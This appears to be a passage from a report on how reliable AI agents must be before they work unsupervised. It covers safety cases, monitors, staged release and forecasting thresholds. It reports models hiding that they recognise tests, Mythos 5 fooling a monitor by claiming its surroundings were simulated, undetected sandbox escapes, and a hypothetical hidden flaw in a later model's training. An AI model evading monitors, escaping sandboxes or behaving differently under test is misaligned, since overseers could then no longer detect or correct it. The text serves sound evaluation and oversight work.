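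An agent's written reasoning is an increasingly poor guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time but said so in 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, therefore wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings. Testers can then alter a model's internal activity to make it less inclined to treat its situation as a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. However, the altered model isn't quite the one that customers will use.

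A cheaper method is to have the agent record how it would handle real requests while employees continue to make the decisions. The company then compares the agent's choices with the employees' choices. Real requests lack the artificial details that reveal a test, though the agent might still notice that its actions have no effect.

### Failures that spread between agents

Testing agents one at a time can miss failures they pick up from one another. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to the US government, warns that agents can accept another agent's faulty output as a premise.

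Failures that spread among agents can undermine the protection a company expects from having several agents check each decision. Suppose each of five agents wrongly approves a payment 2% of the time. If they err independently, a majority will be wrong in about 1 decision in 13,000. But if all five rely on the same faulty report, and each then errs 40% of the time, a majority will be wrong in about 32% of those decisions.

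A company that will run agents in groups should therefore test them in groups and count each group as one trial. If 100 agents work together, 300,000 individual tasks amount to only 3,000 trials. If none of those trials fails, they show that group-wide failures happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

### Predicting rare failures from small samples

When the test tasks do resemble real ones, testers can sometimes estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem, estimating how often random text would make a small language model choose a particular rare word next. One of their methods searched for text that produced the word, then corrected for how much more often the search found such text than random sampling would. Another fitted a probability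 distribution to the scores the model gave possible next words and extended it to rarer cases. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and the search worked better. But both need an exact description of how the inputs arise, and nobody has one for the messages customers send.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), developed a method for full-sized models. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour. That probability may be tiny, but testers can often estimate it without waiting for the behaviour, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. A larger set of queries will usually include one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set. Jones and colleagues found that this maximum rises in a regular way. If pₙ is the highest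 probability among n queries, then approximately

−log pₙ = A × n^(−k)

where the testers estimate A and k from their sample. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The left side, using logarithms to base 10, has fallen from 5 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.8 again, so the worst of a million queries would have about a 1 in 360 chance.

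Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours, including helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. That could save a developer a lot of testing, but only if later queries come from the same population as the tested ones and the pattern continues. Testers can check the pattern by using 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000. But they can't use the pattern to find a failure triggered by one unusual phrase if the sample contains nothing like it. The probabilities are also harder to calculate when a failure requires a long series of actions, as it often does with agents.

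### Concentrating tests on dangerous situations

Most driving is uneventful, so most test miles reveal little about crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by training the simulated cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. They then corrected the crash rate for how rare such manoeuvres are on real roads. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

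The same approach can work for agents. If wₛ is the share of real tasks that involve situation s, and Fₛ is the agent's failure rate in that situation, its overall failure rate is

F = Σ wₛFₛ

Suppose the database agent can destroy data only in tasks that involve a live database, which make up 1% of its work. If it completes 3,000 of those tasks without destroying data, its failure rate on them is below 1 in 1,000, and its overall rate is below 1 in 100,000. Showing the same thing with an ordinary mix of tasks would take 300,000 tasks.

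The result depends on how well the testers know real work. If 10% of real tasks involve a live database, the same 3,000 tests show only that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The sum also leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody thought of. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises had this gap.

An agent may also recognise a simulation more easily if it is full of hazards. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings weren't real. They were correct, so the simulation may have made them look more dangerous than they would be in real use. A model that behaves carefully because it suspects a test would instead look safer than it is.

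### Engineering without a full specification

Engineers sometimes build devices that work the first time in conditions they could never fully reproduce in a test. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes, gives the example of a Parker Solar Probe component that had to work inside the sun's corona. Byrnes's colleagues at an engineering firm where he used to work helped build it. They couldn't count failure-free flights, so they relied on understanding.

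In Byrnes's account, the engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will meet. They then build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails. They measure heat, vibration and so on in laboratory tests and compare the measurements with the predictions. If a device survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers learn that they don't understand it, which they couldn't learn from a count of passes alone.

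Byrnes doubts that anyone can do the same for AGI yet. A sensor's designer can state how often it must take a reading and how much noise is acceptable. Nobody could have written an equivalent specification for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because Amazon's later businesses, such as cloud computing, hadn't been invented. An AGI that founded and ran companies would be valuable because it worked out what to do in situations nobody had foreseen.

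One response is to specify only what the AGI must not do, such as breaking the law. Byrnes answers that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows them to the letter. If it follows their spirit, a long list adds little to "Don't do bad things", and engineers don't know how to guarantee that it will do either. He still thinks developers must eventually reach the standard of high-reliability engineering, because AGI will get opportunities to gain irreversible power, and no safe test can fully reproduce those opportunities. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the system's motivations instead of its individual actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

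A commenter on the post suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but could still fail in cold rain. That is a strong objection if the goal is an AGI that can work anywhere, but a company can keep a narrow agent close to the conditions it was built for. The company can write down who is entitled to a refund, block every other kind of payment and pass unusual requests to a person. Another commenter recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from the outcomes to avoid and the situations that could lead to them, and don't require anyone to specify every correct action.

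### Safety cases

No single piece of evidence covers all these problems, so a developer has to combine several. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, so critics can see where the argument is weakest.

Anthropic (2025) published an early example, arguing that the models it had in summer 2025 posed no significant risk of actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misaligned models has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the models' actual training, and its alignment tests. Another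 claim is that if such misalignment had gone unnoticed, other safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Several lines of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two arguments for an agent's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%. Adding more arguments with the same assumption wouldn't bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 5%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Its failure to foresee the Mythos 5 incident also suggests that outsiders should give its alignment tests less weight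 than they otherwise might.

The developer usually writes the safety case and profits if people accept it. An independent critic who can run new tests is therefore more useful than one who can only read the argument. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and employees so METR can investigate the 2026 incidents itself.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A company can also make an agent's failures less harmful without making them rarer. It can restrict the agent's internet access, cap its payments, or keep backups that the agent can't reach. Engineers can test these limits more thoroughly than they can test the agent, as with a simple safety system in a car. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous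 capabilities* (2026).

Limits can fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The design was sound but was set up incorrectly, so checking the design wouldn't have revealed the problem. Someone needed to try to reach the internet from inside the finished test environment.

Monitors are more flexible than fixed limits, but agents can mislead them. Companies typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, as UK AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible. With that reasoning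 removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of those in another incident, which looked more like a normal exercise. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents catch this behaviour reliably, but known incidents are easier to catch than new ones.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. One UK AISI experiment tested whether models could escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to ifeng, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected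 in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Fixed limits therefore protect more dependably against severe harm, and monitors are better suited to problems the limits allow. A limit also has to cover total damage, since an agent can repeat a small wrong payment thousands of times.

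### Staged release

Even a thorough test can't reproduce how people will react to an agent. Customers may ask it new kinds of questions, and fraudsters will look for its weaknesses and tell one another what they find. The company can learn about these reactions only by releasing the agent, so it makes sense to start with a limited release, as regulators did with driverless cars.

The company can use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand the release. If one stage passes without a failure and the next has g times as many tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the agent will average no more than 3g failures in that next stage. If it doubles the number of tasks, it risks up to about six failures. If each failure could cost at most $200, the company risks about $1,200, but if each could cost $1 million, it should expand more slowly or find a way to limit the damage.

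This calculation assumes that the company hears about failures before it moves to the next stage. The Philadelphia police took 81 days to learn of the false tip. If the company doubled the release every week and took as long to discover a failure, it would have doubled the release 11 times by then, and the agent would be doing about 2,000 times as much work as when the failure happened. Each stage should last long enough for complaints to arrive, audits to finish and delayed harm to appear.

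Companies also have to look for failures that nobody reports. Anthropic's first search for similar incidents missed one because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further incidents of similar severity. Few companies that use agents could afford a search on that scale, so they need to learn from one another. Princeton University recommends a shared system for reporting agents' failures, modelled on the one aviation workers use. It also recommends regular retesting, because newer models aren't always more reliable.

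### An evidence file for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 500 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them without supervision. An employee costs $5 per request and the agent costs $1, so the agent would save $2,000 a day. The average refund is $40. The shop limits each refund to $200 and the daily total to $25,000, and sends money only to the card used for the order. The agent can access only the current customer's orders.

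Before the agent pays anyone, the shop runs it for 30 days alongside its employees, who still make every decision. The shop also repeats some requests several times to check whether the agent answers consistently. In an example from Princeton University, an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts enforces the company's policy unevenly and could create legal liability. The shop's evidence file might look like this (the results are invented).

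| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely pays refunds it shouldn't | 90 wrong refunds proposed in 15,000 real requests, or 0.6% | Employees may share its mistakes |
| It treats identical requests alike | 288 of 300 requests had the same result five times; employees take over the kinds that didn't | Customers may word requests in new ways |
| Known tricks rarely fool it | No wrong refunds in 3,000 varied tests with edited receipts or hidden instructions | Fraudsters may invent new tricks |
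| The payment limits work | The live system blocked all 1,000 forbidden payments that testers tried | A later change to the settings may disable a limit |
| It rarely makes the same mistake on many requests at once | No such episode in 30 days | 30 days is a short record |

Ordinary mistakes are affordable. At a rate of 0.6%, the agent would pay about three wrong refunds a day, for a total of $120. Known tricks are a smaller problem. The 3,000 clean tests show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed. If 1 request in 500 involves such a trick, the agent would be fooled less than once in 500,000 requests, or about 1,000 days of work.

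An episode in which many requests go wrong together is more worrying. Fraudsters might share a trick that always works, or the agent might misread a new policy. Failures within an episode aren't independent, so the shop should count days instead of requests, and it has only 30 days to count. By the rule of three, there could be as many as one episode every ten days. If each cost the daily limit of $25,000, the average loss would be $2,500 a day, more than the agent saves.

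The shop could run the trial for another year to show that episodes are rarer. A much cheaper option is to add a rule that stops all refunds when they exceed $2,500 in an hour and lets only an employee restart them. An episode that triggered the rule would then cost at most $2,500, or $250 a day on average if episodes stayed as frequent. To catch slower losses, employees could check 50 random refunds a day for another $250. If a fault made 10% of refunds wrong, a day's check would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the agent would save about $1,380 a day.

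The shop can then let the agent handle 5% of requests, later 25%, and eventually all of them, while watching for fraudsters who change their methods. If the model or refund policy changes, the agent should go back to working alongside employees until it has repeated the tests. An agent that manages the shop's only customer database would need different evidence, because no payment limit would cap the damage. The nearest equivalent to a payment limit is a backup that the agent can't alter, which the shop would have to practise restoring.

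## What standard should a threshold set, and how could it be written?

The online shop in the last section could decide how reliable its refund agent had to be because it knew what a wrong refund would cost. A threshold for AI in general has to work for many jobs. It could require AI to fail no more often than people do, set a fixed maximum failure rate, set stricter limits for more harmful failures, or only require AI to do more good than harm.

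### As reliable as which people?

How reliable AI must be to match humans depends on which people it has to match. Suppose 100 database administrators do 10,000 tasks each. The 20 careful ones each make a serious mistake once in 20,000 tasks, the 70 typical ones once in 10,000, and the 10 careless ones once in 500.

| Standard | Serious mistakes | Clean tasks needed to show it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
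| Average of all administrators | 1 in 3,600 | 10,700 |
| Median administrator | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Careful administrator | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

The average is much worse than the median because the ten careless administrators make over 70% of the mistakes. An agent that only matched the average would make nearly three times as many serious mistakes as most of the people it replaced.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that the careful-driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless.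 A draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard.

The department's draft principles describe how a careful driver behaves, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department decided against a numerical target because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically significant results, and its crash records are unreliable in some areas. A crash rate would also come too late, since the government must decide whether to authorise a car before the car has a record.

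The department reasons that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. But good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, as with Gavran's road test. Behaviour is also hard to use in a forecast, because two examiners could disagree about it. A forecaster could ask when a regulator will first authorise a car, but the answer would depend partly on politics.

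A comparison with people should also specify whether it includes the colleagues and procedures that catch their mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the median administrator's serious mistakes, so that only one task in 100,000 does damage. An agent working without a reviewer would have to reach that rate alone. If the same reviewer checked the agent but caught only half of its serious mistakes because they were less familiar, the agent could make one in every 50,000 tasks and still match that rate. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

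An agent that fails as often as people do could still do more damage, because all its copies could make the same mistake on the same day. Vance's rough estimates of human failure rates don't cover ordinary office work.

### Fixed failure rates

A threshold that sets a fixed accuracy rate avoids the need to measure human accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that language model agents are on track to reach that level.

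They offer this range as a judgment, but the earlier break-even formula provides a check. For a task that is worth $100 and costs $5 to run, three nines is the break-even rate if the average failure loses about $95,000, and five nines if it loses about $9.5 million. The range is therefore reasonable for high-stakes work but far too strict for tasks where a failure loses $100, which need a success rate of only 52.5%. The range is also wide. Showing five nines takes 300,000 tasks without a failure, compared with 3,000 for three nines, and on METR's curve the two extra nines would delay a forecast by almost three years.

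Rabanser and colleagues also cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, that limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 types of failure that could cause an accident, and dividing the goal equally among them gives one in a billion hours for each.

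The FAA doesn't accept the number alone as sufficient evidence. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, and a design that meets the number can still fall short if experience indicates that such a failure can happen. The probability values date from the Concorde programme. Engineers use them for hazards whose probability they can control statistically, such as the failure of known components, and the FAA says they are not goals for accident rates.

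Nobody can use this method to calculate an AI agent's chance of deleting a database, so the agent's developer would have to rely much more on testing. If each task takes ten minutes, one failure in a billion hours is one in 6 billion tasks. Showing that rate would take 18 billion tasks without a failure, which would cost $90 billion at $5 per task.

Industrial safety uses less extreme figures. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* lists the standard's four safety integrity levels. The standard has one set of limits for safety functions needed less than once a year and another for those needed more often.

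| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues write that level 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. This is ten times too strict, because level 4 only requires a probability below 1 in 10,000. Lundteigen adds that some industries exclude level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

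These levels apply to a safety function, not to the equipment it protects. For an AI agent, the safety function would be a limit or an emergency stop. Suppose the refund shop suffers a wave of fraud every two years, and its rule for stopping refunds fails once in every 200 times it is needed, which is within level 2. A wave would then continue unchecked about once in 400 years.

Even for simple equipment, the calculated failure rate depends on assumptions. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works out how often an emergency shut-off with backup sensors and valves would fail. If yearly tests find every hidden fault, the shut-off fails about once in 777 demands. The same equipment fails once in 295 demands if the tests miss some faults and backup sensors fail together somewhat more often.

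### Stricter limits for worse failures

Under a fixed failure rate, a spelling mistake counts as much as a deleted database. Aviation avoids this by setting lower limits for more harmful failures. The FAA allows a minor problem, such as slight discomfort for passengers, about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major problem, which may cause injuries, and once in 10 million for a hazardous one, which may kill a few people. For a catastrophe, it is once in a billion.

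A similar scale for AI agents could use financial losses.

| Loss from a failure | Limit | Clean tasks needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Up to $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Up to $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Each row allows an average loss of at most $1 per task. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss would want a stricter limit in the last row.

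Someone still has to decide how bad each failure is, which is difficult for harms such as leaked medical records. Aviation sorts failures into broad categories of severity instead of pricing them, and a threshold for AI could do the same. The strictest limits on failure rates are so expensive to test that restricting what the agent can access would usually be a more sensible way to prevent the worst losses. If a failure could do unlimited damage, no failure rate would be low enough on this scale, and the threshold would have to require restrictions on access.

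### More good than harm

Strict standards can also lead to more deaths by delaying a useful technology. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes *The Enemy of Good*, a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. In every scenario, introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives in the long term than waiting for safer ones. In most scenarios, it also saved more lives in the short term.

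In one example, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save only 580,000. Most of the benefit of the earlier release comes from the cars improving with use and people having 20 more years to adopt them, and much less comes from the cars being 10% safer at the start.

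Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they are better than average. She thought a crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, so the best time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, but said this had no influence on the study.)

This standard can conflict with the British one. If careful drivers are more than 10% safer than average, Britain would keep the early cars in RAND's model off the road, even though the model predicts they would save lives.

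The argument for early release is weaker for AI agents. Developers can learn from supervised agents, so keeping the supervision need not slow improvement much. The worst failures could also be much larger than a car crash. Suppose unsupervised agents bring benefits of $10 billion a year but could cause a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 5% a year, society gains $5 billion a year on average, but if it is 15%, society loses $5 billion. Five years without a disaster would hardly settle which chance is right, since that would happen 77% of the time if the chance were 5% and 44% of the time if it were 15%.

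Each standard could become a clause in a definition of transformative AI or AGI.

| Standard | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Causes serious harm no more often than the people who now do the work | Careless workers lower the standard |
| Careful person | Causes serious harm no more often than a careful and competent worker | Someone must decide who counts as careful |
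| Fixed rate | Completes at least 99.99% of tasks correctly | Ignores how much harm a failure does |
| Rates based on severity | Keeps each kind of failure below a limit that falls as the harm rises | The strictest limits are too expensive to test |
| Net benefit | Does more good than harm when it works unsupervised | Rare disasters can decide the answer |

Failure rate limits that depend on severity seem the best choice for most work, because they are strict only where failures are serious. Human failure rates can help set the limits where good records exist, as they do for driving.

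### One threshold or three milestones?

A definition could combine reliability with ability and economic impact in one threshold. Alternatively, forecasters could treat them as three milestones:

- AI can do the work, meaning that it usually succeeds at realistic tasks.
- People can leave AI to do the work, because its harmful failures are rare enough without supervision.
- AI has changed the economy on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

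A combined threshold gives a single date that is easy to report and compare with other forecasts, but it hides the reasons behind the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the three milestones probabilities of 80%, 40% and 30% by 2032. The probability that all three happen by then could be anything from 0% to 30%, depending on how closely they are related. Someone told only that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2032 can't tell whether the forecaster doubts AI's ability, its reliability or the speed of adoption.

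The milestones may also happen in a different order. AI could change the economy through work that is easy to check before anyone can leave it unsupervised. Under a combined threshold, transformative AI would then not have arrived, even though the transformation was under way. This is a strong reason to keep reliability out of a definition based on impact.

Separate dates are also more useful for decisions. A government preparing for misuse needs to know when AI will be able to do dangerous work, even if unreliably. An insurer needs to know when companies will stop supervising it, and a finance ministry needs to know when it will affect wages and taxes.

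The gap between the first two milestones could be large. Morris and colleagues think full autonomy will probably require AI that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while their "Competent AGI" level requires only the 50th.

However, separate milestones let people choose whichever one suits them. A company could announce AGI at the first, while a sceptic waited for the third. Forecasters would also have more questions to write and resolve. The second milestone would be especially hard to resolve, since people will stop supervising AI at different times in different jobs.

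### A question that someone could resolve

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. There is no agreement on what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Nobody can list all the tasks an agent will encounter, and its software, data and users keep changing. A forecasting question has to define failure and specify the tasks and conditions in advance, so its answer applies only to the work it specifies.

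The question for the second milestone could read, "Before 2032, will an AI system pass the test below twice, with new tasks each time and nobody approving its actions?"

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task set | 63,000 computer-based tasks, with 6,300 from each of ten occupations; a random sample of recent work from many employers, which the developer has not seen |
| Conditions | Realistic copies of the employers' systems, including ordinary faults and unclear instructions; one attempt per task |
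| Success rate | Above 90% in every occupation, which requires experts to accept at least 5,710 of the 6,300 results |
| Serious failures | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, which allows no more than two in the whole test; a failure is serious if it would cause an injury, a leak of private data or more than $10,000 of damage |
| Severity limit | Fixed controls that cap losses at $100,000 per task and $1 million per day, and that testers have tried to break |
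| Confidence level | 95% for the success rate and for the rate of serious failures |
| Resolution | An independent tester publishes the results; the question is void if nobody runs the test |

The success rate can be as low as 90% because most failures only waste time and money. The limit on serious failures determines the sample size. Two or fewer serious failures in 63,000 tasks would be enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass this part of the test 97% of the time. With the $100,000 cap, serious failures would cause less than $10 of financial damage per task on average.

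The second test makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. If ten developers each submitted a system exactly at the limit for serious failures, there would be a 40% chance that at least one met that limit in a single test, but only about a 2.5% chance that at least one met it in both. Running both tests would cost $630,000 at $5 per task. At ten minutes per result, checking them all would take one expert 21,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. That is expensive, but a government or a large AI company could afford it.

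The limit on serious failures applies to all ten occupations together, so a system could meet it while failing seriously in almost 1 in 1,000 tasks in one occupation and never in the others. Testing each occupation to the same standard would take ten times as many tasks.

### Where the question gives the wrong answer

None of the four systems below does ten office jobs, so none would pass the test as written. Applying the test's other requirements to the work each system does shows whether those requirements make sense.

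OpenAI's theorem-proving model would fail a threshold that counted unanswered problems as failures, since it produced results for only 9.3% of the problems it tried. That would wrongly imply that mathematicians can't leave it to work alone, even though its failed attempts do little harm. Counting only the results that OpenAI released would correct this, since OpenAI withdrew or repaired only about 5% of them in the first few days. But if the threshold ignored unanswered tasks, an office agent could pass by refusing everything difficult. The threshold would need to include a minimum share of tasks to complete, and that share would have to be much lower for unsolved mathematical problems than for office work.

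The refund agent would pass too easily. It rarely made mistakes, and its $200 limit on refunds is far below the $10,000 loss that counts as a serious failure. It could pass even without the shop's rule for stopping a sudden rise in refunds, although fraudsters could then take $25,000 in a day through many small payments. Related losses should count as one failure, and the question should set a limit on how often such failures happen. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once a year on average, the shop would need about three years without one.

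The limit on serious failures, 1 in 10,000, is too lenient for robotaxis. If a typical trip is five miles, Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers would have an injury crash about once in 53,000 trips. A robotaxi twice as dangerous would have one about every 26,500 trips and still easily meet the limit. A limit based on human crash rates would work better.

A reliability threshold could misclassify an AI that automates AI research in either direction. OpenAI's agents would fail it because they completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. But agents with a similar success rate could still greatly accelerate research if people or other programs could easily identify the experiments that worked. They might help build the first system that passes, in which case the question would resolve positively only after AI had transformed AI research.

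A system could also pass the test despite having put a hidden flaw into the training of a later model. The damage might appear months after the test and far exceed $100,000, because the test's controls would not apply to the later model. Testers would therefore also need to examine the models the system had helped to build before anyone left it unsupervised.
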